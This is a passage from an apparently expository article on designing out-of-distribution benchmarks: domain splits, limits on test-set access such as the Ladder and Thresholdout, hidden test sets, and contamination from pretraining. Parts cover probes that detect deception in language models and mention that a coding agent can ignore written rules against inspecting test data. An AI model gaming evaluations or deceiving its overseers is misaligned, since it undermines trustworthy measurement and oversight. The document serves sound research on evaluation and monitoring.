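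| DomainNet: quick drawings, photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With three domains, the advantage fell by 35% to 79%. In a simple model where a setting's advantage in one domain is unrelated to its advantage in the others, the gain from picking the best setting is proportional to 1/√*K* for *K* domains, so it falls by 42% with three. Three of the four groups come close to this. The same model predicts that ten domains would remove about two thirds of the gain.

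Using several test domains doesn't protect against fitting to the test data if developers can submit a different model for each domain. After the Algonauts deadline, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues used the published scores to pick their best past submission for each test film and person, which raised their average from 0.2085 to 0.2105. Using several domains also offers little protection against fitting something they all share. If every test hospital used the same scanner, a developer could still tune a model to that scanner.

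Yu and colleagues point out that their recommendation requires larger datasets with more domains. Most standard datasets have only four domains, so they kept a single test domain for those.

### Held-out datasets for models that oversee other models

Researchers often hold out whole datasets when they test an oversight model, which judges or monitors the output of another AI system. They do this because developers have to train such a model on easier cases and hope that it generalises to cases where people cannot reliably judge the answers.

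In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) imitate this with pairs of datasets. They train a reward model, which predicts which of two responses follows an instruction better, on a source dataset and test it on a target dataset. Some targets change the subject or the difficulty, and others check for specific mistakes. One of these contains instructions that offer the responder a reward for disobeying them.

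High in-distribution accuracy was again a poor predictor of performance on the targets. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, scored 94% on in-distribution data but did worse on the targets than a method that scored 86%. The second method was still close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts in the final benchmark.

Clymer and colleagues give developers source data for training but assign no separate shifts for development. They chose their 15 shifts from a pool of 69, partly because standard fine-tuning generalised badly on them. The other 54 could serve for development, but models already do well on many of them, so a developer might see little difference between methods. Dividing the 15 hard shifts between development and testing would be better. Eight of them share a source dataset, so some of these could be used for development and others for testing, with the same training data.

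Later work on probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, comes closer to using separate datasets for development and testing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic text to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They divided four outside datasets into development and test parts and kept two more, on mental health and on attempts to provoke harmful output, entirely for testing. The type of probe with the highest average score on the development data scored slightly lower than another type on the test data.

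*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for deception. It trains probes on simple true and false statements and tests them on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. It uses 50 examples from each of three of those datasets to choose the probe with the best average, and does not use the other seven for that choice.

Both studies therefore have shifted development data, but neither reserves a whole dataset for development alone. Their development examples come from datasets that they also test on, so they measure generalisation to new sources only on the other test sets. An average over all the test sets combines results on sources used in development with results on new ones.

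Two other studies hold out whole types of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest model responses. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on cases in which a model follows an instruction to deceive, then tests them on three other types. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on four types, including cases in which a model poses as a human or hides what it knows about a user's gender. Both studies use the held-out types to measure generalisation, but a designer could keep one type for development and test on the others. Two of the types are very similar because both put the model under pressure in harmful situations, so they should both be used for development or both for testing.

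### Fewer datasets, uneven scores and public labels

Each dataset kept for development leaves one fewer for testing, which makes the average score less precise, as with hospitals. If the difference between two methods varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average difference is 5 points over four test datasets and about 7 over two. Most fields have only a handful of suitable datasets, so a designer may be unable to measure small improvements.

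Scores from different datasets are also hard to combine. In the table of Transformer architectures, accuracy varies by 79 points on SCAN but only 4 on COGS, so an average of the two would rank the architectures mostly by their SCAN scores. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues did not average scores across their three categories when they chose the hyperparameters for the test. Missing data can cause a similar problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, only one of the four language models has data for all three held-out types of lie, so the models' averages would cover different tests.

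Clymer and colleagues put their datasets on a common scale with

(*S* − *Z*) / *T*,

where *S* is accuracy on the target after training on the source, *Z* is the accuracy of an untuned baseline, and *T* is the best accuracy after training on target data. If these are 65%, 55% and 90%, the score is 11%. This corrects for targets that are easy from the start or too hard for the underlying model. Someone has to train on target data to find *T*, which is a job for the benchmark's designer.

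Development also takes more computation, because every candidate has to run on every development dataset. Simonyan and colleagues tried 120 configurations of GenMol. Running each configuration once on all 11 validation tasks takes about 2.5 million molecule evaluations at the tasks' standard limits.

Once all the datasets are public, only the rules stop a developer from tuning on the test ones. The split can also fail without anyone breaking a rule, if a method was developed on a task that later became a test task. PMO-Dock takes its hit-generation task from the paper that introduced Saturn, the method that won that category. Freezing Saturn's hyperparameters does not remove any earlier design choices that suited the task. This may not explain Saturn's win, since GenMol came third on the lead-optimisation task, which came from GenMol's paper.

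A dataset made after the methods avoids this problem the first time it is used, because nobody could have tuned those methods on it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight existing probes on a new dataset in which language models play characters who hold false beliefs. Developers of later probes can tune them on this dataset.

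## How can access to the test set be limited?

A rule against tuning on public test data depends on developers keeping it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they have. Designers can also restrict what developers are able to see. The main controls, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Control | What developers get | What prevents a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Test inputs, labels and any score they care to compute | Their honesty |
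| Query budget | A fixed number of test scores | Their honesty, or software that counts |
| Coarse or noisy feedback | Scores with some of the information removed | The scoring program |
| Scoring server | Test inputs and scores, but no labels | The host |
| Unreleased test set | Scores only | The host |

### A promise not to look

Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans a translation test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related languages of Namibia and Angola. All 600 items are due to become public in the last quarter of 2026. Developers may use 420 of them however they like, but they promise not to look at the other 180, the blind set, while building a system. The headline score comes from the blind set.

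This costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can check a published score. But even an honest developer can leak information from the blind set, because the rules allow developers to run a system on all 600 items and break the scores down by eleven phenomena, such as negation. A developer who sees a low score for negation and then works on negation has used the blind set without reading any of its items. Limiting the breakdown to the 420 development items would prevent this.

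### A fixed number of queries

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz want researchers who select models on the test domain to state how they limit access to it. Their own limit of 20 queries rules out early stopping, because scoring one run at 50 checkpoints would take 50 queries.

A query budget like this is hard to enforce. DomainBed's test data are public, so researchers have to count their own queries. The limit also applies to each algorithm separately, so someone who tries ten variants of one idea gets 200 queries. ALFRED's limit of one submission a week is firmer because a server enforces it, but it still allows 52 submissions a year per account.

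### The Ladder

A host can also make each score less informative instead of limiting the number of queries. Kaggle rounds its scores, but only to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that this is far too fine to stop an attack in which a competitor submits random answers, keeps the better-scoring half and combines them by majority vote. The attack works whenever the published scores are within 1/√*n* of the exact ones, where *n* is the number of test labels. With 4,000 labels that is 1.6 percentage points, so rounding coarsely enough to stop the attack would hide many real differences between models.

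Their alternative, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it clearly beats the old best. The host chooses a step size η and keeps a record *R* of the best error so far. For each submission *f*, the host:

1. computes *L*<sub>S</sub>(*f*), the fraction of test examples that *f* gets wrong;
2. if *L*<sub>S</sub>(*f*) < *R* − η, replaces *R* with *L*<sub>S</sub>(*f*), rounded to the nearest multiple of η;
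3. shows the competitor *R*, whether or not it has changed.

Suppose η is one percentage point and the best error so far is 20%. Submissions with errors of 19.4% and 35% both get the answer "20%". A submission with an error of 18.7% gets the answer "19%".

The record can improve only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, and between improvements a competitor learns only that there was none. The whole exchange therefore contains little information about the test labels. Blum and Hardt prove that, for *k* submissions and a suitable η, the record stays within an error of the order of

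(log(*kn*) / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>

of the true error of the best submission. With ordinary scores, the voting attack produces an error of the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*.

The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the theorem guarantees only that the record is within about 22 points of the truth at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of η. The Ladder did far better when Blum and Hardt attacked it in a simulation with 4,000 labels. The bias was no larger than luck would produce in the best of the random submissions, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 submissions. If submitters saw nearly exact scores instead, the same number of submissions would make random guessing look about 61% accurate.

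The simulation used a version that sets its own step size. A submission has to beat the current best by more than *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples and *s* is the standard deviation, across those examples, of the difference between the two models' losses. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of 4,000 examples, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points. If that happens on only 2% of them, the margin is about 0.2 points, so a submission that is similar to the current best needs a smaller improvement.

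Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder would not have made the ranking much worse. It could not show how the competitors would have worked with less feedback. Someone whose new idea fails does not learn whether it nearly worked, so the Ladder is much better suited to a leaderboard than to everyday development.

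### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a safeguard for a developer who can study the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program. The program, Thresholdout, has a threshold *T* and a budget *B*. For each model that the developer submits, it:

1. computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data;
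2. reports the training accuracy if the two differ by less than *T* plus some random noise;
3. otherwise reports the held-out accuracy plus fresh noise, and reduces *B* by one;
4. stops answering when *B* reaches zero.

With *T* at four points, if a model has 92% accuracy in training and 90% on the held-out data, the developer usually receives the answer "92%" and learns only that the two accuracies are close. If the accuracies are 92% and 75%, the developer receives an answer near 75%, and the budget falls.

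The noise provides differential privacy, which means that changing any one held-out example would hardly change the probability of any sequence of answers. The developer therefore cannot learn enough about individual examples to fit them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the model's true accuracy, until *B* models have overfitted the training data. For *m* models and a failure probability β, the number of held-out examples has to be of the order of

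(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × min(*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))).

With this method, the number of models can grow exponentially with the number of examples, as long as few of the models overfit. *The Generic Holdout* describes the method as allowing only a quadratic number of queries, which is roughly the limit on the number of models that overfit.

The proof's constants are very large. With 1,000 models, ten of which overfit, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out examples for a tolerance of five points at 95% confidence.

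*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) describes a test of Thresholdout with 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes, none related to the label. The researchers picked attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set because that set had helped to choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the value of the threshold *T*. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the researchers still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

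Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which has a simpler guarantee. It answers up to *m* yes/no questions about the held-out data but stops after *B* answers of "yes". There are at most about *m*<sup>*B*</sup> possible sequences of answers, so Bertran and colleagues' bound for short messages applies. If a developer asks 1,000 times whether a model beats the current best by two points, and the host allows three answers of "yes", the final score on 5,000 examples is within about five points of its true value at 95% confidence. For a benchmark with a few thousand test examples, this guarantee is more useful than the general theorem for either of the other two algorithms.

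### Using them on shifted data

Thresholdout needs a change when the test set is shifted. If every model scores near 100% on the training data and 60% on the shifted test set, the two scores always differ by more than *T*, and every query uses up some of the budget. But the proof does not require the score that is compared with the test score to come from the training data. A designer could use a shifted validation set instead, so that a query uses up the budget only when the validation and test scores differ by more than *T*.

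The Ladder and Thresholdout both assume that the held-out examples are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution may differ from the training distribution, but scans from a few hospitals are not independent draws from hospitals in general.

Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout prevents a developer from fitting the shift, because they only keep the score a reliable estimate of accuracy on fresh data with the same shift. On VQA-CP, the Ladder would record the gain from inverting the answer frequencies, and Thresholdout would report it correctly. A strict query budget does not help much either, because a developer needs only two queries to learn that avoiding common answers raises the score.

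Blum and Hardt left testing the Ladder in a live competition to future work. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose to limit the number of queries, though they mention noisy scores as an alternative. A fixed limit is much easier to explain, which may have mattered more than the theory.

### Hidden labels and hidden questions

Kaggle competitors usually get the test inputs without the labels and submit a list of predictions. The host computes the scores, so it can enforce any of the limits above. But developers who have the inputs can still work out what the shift is, adapt a model to the unlabelled data or, if the test set is small, label it themselves.

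To hide the inputs as well, the host has to run every model. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, do this for a benchmark of Thai law. Each of its 1,670 items gives the facts of a real court case and asks for the verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. They divided the items into three parts:

| Part | Items | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 500 | Never published |
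| Validation | 498 | Public, with the court's answers |
| Reserve | 672 | Kept back to replace the test set if it leaks |

The test and validation sets were drawn in the same way, with 29 or 30 test items from each of 17 areas of law and the same mix of unchanged, amended and repealed laws. No validation item shares a question with a test item.

To check that the sets match, they scored 13 models on both, in three settings: from memory, with a search tool, and with the relevant law supplied. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model's two scores differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most. The rank correlation between the sets was 0.97 to 0.99.

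Because the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on validation than on the hidden test has probably cheated by training on the public answers. This check cannot catch small gains, since a model that gained 0.1 points this way would look like the others. The check is also based on models that scored below 6, so the normal gap between the two scores is less certain for the strongest models, the best of which scores 7.78 on the leaderboard.

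A host needs to limit submissions even if nobody outside can see the test, because a company can still submit many versions of a model and publicise the best. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite an audit that found companies doing this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

### When a gap is no longer suspicious

If the validation and test sets have different shifts, a model's scores on them can differ greatly even when its developer hasn't cheated. The standard model on Camelyon17 scored about 15 points lower at the test hospital than at the validation hospital, so a host who treated that gap as evidence of cheating would have wrongly accused the developer.

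Comparing a model's gap between validation and test scores with other models' gaps helps only a little, because models differ in which shifts they handle well even when nobody has cheated. On ALFRED, for example, ABP did better in the new test rooms than in the new validation rooms, while the reverse was true of the agent built by Kim and colleagues.

A designer can separate the two causes by keeping back a third set, a hidden twin that matches the public validation set in its shift. The gap then has two parts:

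validation − test = (validation − twin) + (twin − test).

The first difference should be close to zero, as in NitiBench+, but it grows if the model was trained on the validation data or its developers tuned it heavily on them. The second difference is the effect of moving to the test's shift. Scores of 90% on validation, 89% on the twin and 70% on the test give little reason to suspect such training or tuning, while scores of 90%, 76% and 70% give strong reason to suspect it.

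The twin can be fairly small, since it only has to reveal large gaps. It should come from the same hospitals or cameras as the validation set; otherwise, differences between domains would also enter the first bracket.

### ARC-AGI's three sets

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests from the ARC Prize. In the third version, an agent plays a grid game without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The ARC Prize publishes results for each public game but only overall scores for the hidden ones. It does not count public scores as progress because developers can tune their systems on those games.

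A semi-private set is useful because testing a company's model often requires the host to send the questions to the company's computers, after which the host can no longer be sure they are secret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public training set, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of the first version of ARC-AGI. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. NitiBench+ has no semi-private set, although 13 of the 33 models on its leaderboard are available only through their providers, so its hidden questions have already gone to outside companies.

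The public games can stand in for the hidden ones only if they are about as hard. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people independently beat each game in the dataset, and the organisers revised or removed games that were too difficult. This rules out impossible games, but one set could still be harder than another. A set of 55 games is also small, so if scores vary widely from game to game, the standard error can be as large as 6.7 points.

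ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) used the same approach on a smaller scale. It gave developers three public games to work on and awarded the prizes by the scores on two hidden ones. With only two hidden games, luck could easily have determined the ranking of agents of similar ability.

### When an AI agent does the developing

AI agents can now write a program, score it and revise it hundreds of times without a person involved. Limits on their access to the test set have to be built into the software, because an agent can ignore a written rule. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) told a coding agent to stay within eight evaluations on each development set and not to inspect individual test examples, but gave it unrestricted access to the files. They concluded that such instructions alone are not enough.

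VeRO is a system that lets coding agents improve other AI agents under controlled conditions. It enforces a limit on evaluations, denies the coding agents access to the test data and stops them from changing the scoring code. The limit is usually eight evaluations, but each covers a full set of 46 to 100 examples, so one search involves roughly 400 to 800 attempts at individual tasks.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategist*, limit what the agent sees as well. Their agent designs procedures that tell smaller language models how to work through a problem, for instance by writing three answers and voting. In each round it proposes five candidates and learns about them from four sets of data:

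| Set | Examples | What the agent sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 100 | Scores and every step of each attempt | Finding out what went wrong |
| Validation | Up to 100 | Overall scores only | Guiding the next round |
| Hidden | Up to 100 | Nothing | Choosing the winner from all rounds |
| Test | 200 | Nothing | Measuring the winner |

The hidden set addresses a problem that *AIRA_2* identified, in which agents used the same validation set to guide the search and to make the final choice. An agent can gradually adapt its designs to the validation examples, but it can't do this with the hidden set because it never sees its scores there. The winning design's score on the hidden set will still be too high, because it is the best of many, so Lu and colleagues measure accuracy on the test set instead.

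All four sets in Strategist come from the same distribution, so the arrangement protects against fitting the sample. For a shifted benchmark, the designer could give the hidden set a different shift from the validation set. The final choice would then favour a candidate that performs well under both shifts.

A small dataset may have too few examples to split into so many parts. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Ursekar and colleagues had only 198 questions, so they used 98 for development and 100 for the test, with no validation set. They chose the version with the best development score, accepting the risk of overfitting because dividing the 98 questions further would leave too few in each scientific field. The test score is still sound, but the chosen version may not be the best one. When they varied the budget from 2 to 32 evaluations, average test accuracy stayed between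 60% and 63%, so extra evaluations neither helped nor did clear harm.

A small validation set can lead to a poor choice even when it is separate from the test set. In one run on a set of mathematics problems, an agent's changes raised accuracy on 60 validation problems from 78% to 92% but produced no such improvement on the 486 test problems.

On GAIA, a set of tasks that require several steps and tools, accuracy on the evaluation set rose from 11.9% with two evaluations to 19.5% with eight, then fell to 17.0% with 32. On a set of customer-service tasks, accuracy kept rising, from 41.2% to 52.8%. These results, from three runs per budget, suggest that a designer should try several query budgets before fixing one, but they do not establish a single safe number of queries.

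### What secrecy costs

By looking at the test data, researchers found some of the worst flaws in shifted benchmarks, such as the inverted answer frequencies in VQA-CP and the easily spotted bridges in CLRS. If those tests had been secret, only the hosts could have found the shortcuts. A developer who sees only an overall score also cannot tell whether a model failed on blurred scans, rare diseases or one hospital's file format.

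Wrong labels are also harder to find in a hidden dataset because outsiders can't inspect them. Even correct labels can go out of date. In one part of the first version of NitiBench, 2.3% of the legal citations no longer matched current law after two years. A matched public set helps here too. If users find ten wrong answers among NitiBench+'s 498 validation items, the hidden 500 probably contain about ten as well, and the host knows what kind of mistake to look for.

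Developers also depend on the host's time and money. With the search tool, the most expensive model on NitiBench+ costs $1.736 per item, or $868 for the whole test. Akarajaradwong and colleagues have not released the search tool or the collection of laws it searches, so outside developers cannot run the setting that decides the ranking, even on the public validation items.

If a hidden test is too inconvenient, researchers may stop using it. GAIA's official test answers are private, and according to Ursekar and colleagues, the community reports results on the validation set instead. They did too, using the same 87 validation tasks to choose the best version of each agent and to calculate its final score.

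A host can reduce some of the drawbacks of secrecy by publishing scores for each type of example, provided each type has many examples and the host limits the number of submissions. When a reserve set replaces the test set, the host can also release the old test set with its labels, so that researchers can study the errors and correct past results.

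## What changes when the benchmark does not control the training data?

Limiting access to the test set restricts what developers can learn about it, but does not affect what a model learned before they started. A generalisation split keeps certain words, styles or combinations out of the benchmark's own training set. Most developers now begin with a model pretrained on a large part of the web, and the benchmark's designer does not control those data. If the held-out words or styles occur there, the test may not be out of distribution for the model.

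### Held-out words that the model already knows

In COGS, some words appear in only one training sentence. "Hedgehog", for example, appears in training only as a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", and the shifted test uses it as an object. A network trained from scratch has to work out the new use. T5 was pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly use "hedgehog" as an object many times. Such exposure helps. *COGS* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that increasing the number of training sentences per word from one to 100 improved all three tested models on new uses of words but not on new sentence structures.

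Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) replaced these words with ones that T5 could not have seen. In one version they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after searching T5's pretraining text to confirm that the strings did not occur there. In the other they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, each with a new embedding. They fine-tuned T5 on each version and also wrote an extra in-distribution (ID) test, which used the replaced words in their familiar role. Accuracies are in per cent, and the full shifted test includes new sentence structures as well:

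| Held-out words | Original ID test | Familiar role | New role | Full shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 99.8 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| Invented strings | 99.8 | 70–78 | 74–80 | 64–69 |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 99.8 | 79.3 | 36.8 | 32.3 |
| New tokens, averaged embeddings | 99.9 | 37.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that exposure had inflated T5's score by 14 to 19 points when measured with the invented strings, and by about 51 when measured with the new tokens. For the strings, the table suggests only that T5 had trouble with the strings themselves, not with moving them to a new role, since it did about as well with them in a new role as in the familiar one.

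With new tokens, the new role did lower accuracy by more than 40 points with random embeddings and about 31 with averaged ones. But with averaged embeddings, T5 already got most examples wrong in the familiar role. With random embeddings, a small T5 with no pretraining scored 75% on the full shifted test, while the pretrained one scored 28%. Pretraining seems to have made it harder for the model to use new embeddings, which is a different problem from having seen the answers, so the 51 points may not measure the size of the leak.

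The original ID test did not reveal this because it contains none of the replaced words. A benchmark with invented vocabulary needs ID validation examples that use the invented words in familiar roles. Otherwise, developers cannot tell whether a model fails because it cannot combine the words or because it cannot handle them at all.

The word-replacement experiment by Sun and colleagues extended this one, with similar results. But exposure probably doesn't explain all of the benefit of pretraining. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or even on program code, also did better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Such corpora contain some English, but presumably few sentences with words like "hedgehog".

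How much invented words lower a model's accuracy also depends on how they are presented. In *DecompSR* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 99% of one-step questions about spatial relations in English and 37% in nonsense words. The prompt gave the same stories in both vocabularies but did not translate individual words, so the model had to work out what the nonsense words meant before it could reason with them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used short, pronounceable nonsense words and found that models readily drew inferences about them when the facts were in the prompt.

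### Sketches in the training data

CLIP is a vision model trained on images and their captions. It does far better than earlier models on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet's training images are mostly photographs, so both sets are out of distribution for a model trained on it. Open versions of CLIP are trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images that includes millions of renditions.

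Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. To see how much close matches mattered, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet's training set. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

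When CLIP was retrained without close matches to the test sketches, its accuracy on them fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model equally accurate on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches seem to explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But deleting the sketches closest to the test images leaves plenty of other sketches. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a training set pruned in this way. They then used the classifier to collect 57 million photographs, trained CLIP on those alone, and cleaned the test sets with it too. These are average accuracies in per cent, with 57 million training images in each row:

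| Training images | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs did not fall. Even 17.8% may be too high, because the classifier's precision was 98% and about a million of the "photographs" may therefore be something else. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests, but does not prove, that it would persist at larger scales.

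The second study corrects the first one's interpretation, but both measurements can be right. Few of CLIP's correct answers depend on near-copies of test images in its training data, but many depend on having seen the style there. Removing duplicates, the usual precaution, therefore does not make the test images' style new to the model.

Exposure can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng and colleagues studied ARO VG-A, which tests whether a model prefers a correct caption to one with its attributes swapped, such as "a red car and a white house" to "a white car and a red house". They used COCO, a set of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for the training data. The attribute-object pairings in the correct captions overlapped with COCO's 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions,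 so a model could often choose correctly by picking the more familiar caption. When they kept only examples in which all or none of the pairings were familiar, the models' ranking changed. Only 1.2% of the examples had no familiar pairings, which is too few for a convincing test.

### Why validation data have to be as new as the test data

Suppose model A answers 70% of unseen questions correctly and has memorised none of the validation set. Model B answers 62% of unseen questions correctly but has memorised 30% of the validation set. On validation, B scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 62 = 73.4% and A scores 70%, so the developer picks B. On a new test, B scores 62%, eight points below A.

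If B had memorised 30% of the test set too, the validation score would predict the test score perfectly, but both would overstate how well B generalises. Agreement between validation and test scores is therefore no evidence that either split is new to the model.

A public validation set also becomes less reliable over time, because later models may train on it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on reworded benchmark questions, which standard filters miss. This raised scores on the original questions and on others from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that were only similar in topic did not have this effect. Keeping a test set private therefore only partly protects it if the public validation set closely resembles it, because a model trained on the validation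 questions may score higher on the test questions without getting better at the task in general.

A benchmark can begin to age before it is published. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on the rules of invented languages, after a search of several large text collections for pieces of those rules. Weeks after a pilot, ChatGPT appeared to recall fragments of at least one rule. This is an anecdote and the cause is uncertain, but designers who try out questions on a hosted model should not assume that the questions stay private.

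Invented vocabulary has an advantage here because it is easy to replace. A designer can generate one set of words for validation and another for the test, and issue new sets when the old ones have spread. However, later models can still learn the kind of problem from published examples, even when the words are new.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C tests vision models on photographs with added blur, noise or compression errors. The web is full of such pictures, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another reduces it to bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. Each distortion has five intensities, and at the strongest, either people or a standard vision model can only guess.

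The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unusual is indirect. One measure of distance between sets of image features was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Models also scored lower on LAION-C, but that doesn't show its distortions are new, because familiar distortions can also be hard. The standard deviation of accuracy across nine LAION-trained models was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other shifted sets, so LAION-C at least separates models that older benchmarks no longer could.

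To check that the images in LAION-C were still recognisable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Because training on the distortions can raise scores this much, they ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

The experiment also suggests a risk in using the same six distortions for validation and test, because anyone able to reproduce them could make as much training data as they liked. It would be safer to use, say, two distortions for validation and the other four for the test, though nobody knows whether the two sets would rank models in the same order. A good score on sticker-covered photographs may also be a poor predictor of performance on scans from a new hospital.

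### Questions written after the cutoff

A question written after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data. If the cutoff is at the end of June, a designer can use questions from July to September for validation and questions from October to December for the test. Validation questions from before the cutoff would bring back the problem with model B.

Models have different training cutoffs, so a fair comparison has to use questions from after the latest cutoff. When a developer trains a model on data more recent than the validation and test questions, the designer needs new questions for both sets. This suits fields that already produce new questions, such as competitions or court cases, much better than fields where an expert needs a week to write each one.

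A question written after a model's training data was collected is unseen, but not necessarily out of distribution. Next year's school exam may test the same skills in the same format as this year's, and a new question can be an old one in different words. The benchmark designer still has to build in a shift in length, combination or domain.

### Applications missing from the fine-tuning data

Designers can also ignore the pretraining data and define the shift relative to the fine-tuning data. AppWorld does this for agents that write code to operate nine simulated applications, carrying out everyday requests such as sending money or finding a song. Every task in its challenge test requires Amazon or Gmail, and no task in training or in the normal test does (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *ToolCompass*).

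The public release has 90 training tasks, 57 development tasks, 168 normal test tasks and 417 challenge tasks. According to *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), the original paper reports 105 training and 60 development tasks, so results from different versions may not match exactly. The tasks are variants of a smaller number of scenarios. *ExpHarness* (2026) lists 56 scenarios for the normal test and 139 for the challenge test.

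These are the percentages of tasks that recent systems completed. The last two rows come from Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EMMA*, and the others from Fang and colleagues:

| System | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no AppWorld training | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no AppWorld training | 70.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard reinforcement learning | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ToolCompass | 78.2 | 70.0 |
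| Claude Opus 5, ACE | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, EMMA | 96.4 | 89.2 |

ToolCompass trains a model to form similar representations of similar functions in different applications. ACE and EMMA keep the model's weights fixed and store written lessons from the training tasks.

The gap between the two tests is a poor measure of the shift. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7 and 12 points lower on the challenge test, even though they had no AppWorld training from which applications could be held out. The challenge tasks may be harder, as in the comparisons by Koh and colleagues. The fine-tuned Qwen models have similar gaps of 10 and 8 points. With ACE, Opus 5 did better on the challenge test, though chance could explain the difference. Developers could find out whether fine-tuning carries over to new applications by scoring the same model on both tests before and after fine-tuning.

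AppWorld's development set contains no Amazon or Gmail tasks, so it is an in-distribution (ID) validation set with respect to applications. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) validates on 55 of the set's 57 tasks, leaving out two with bugs, and reports results on the two test sets separately. *When Should Agents Think?* adds all 57 to the training data, which leaves no official tasks for validation.

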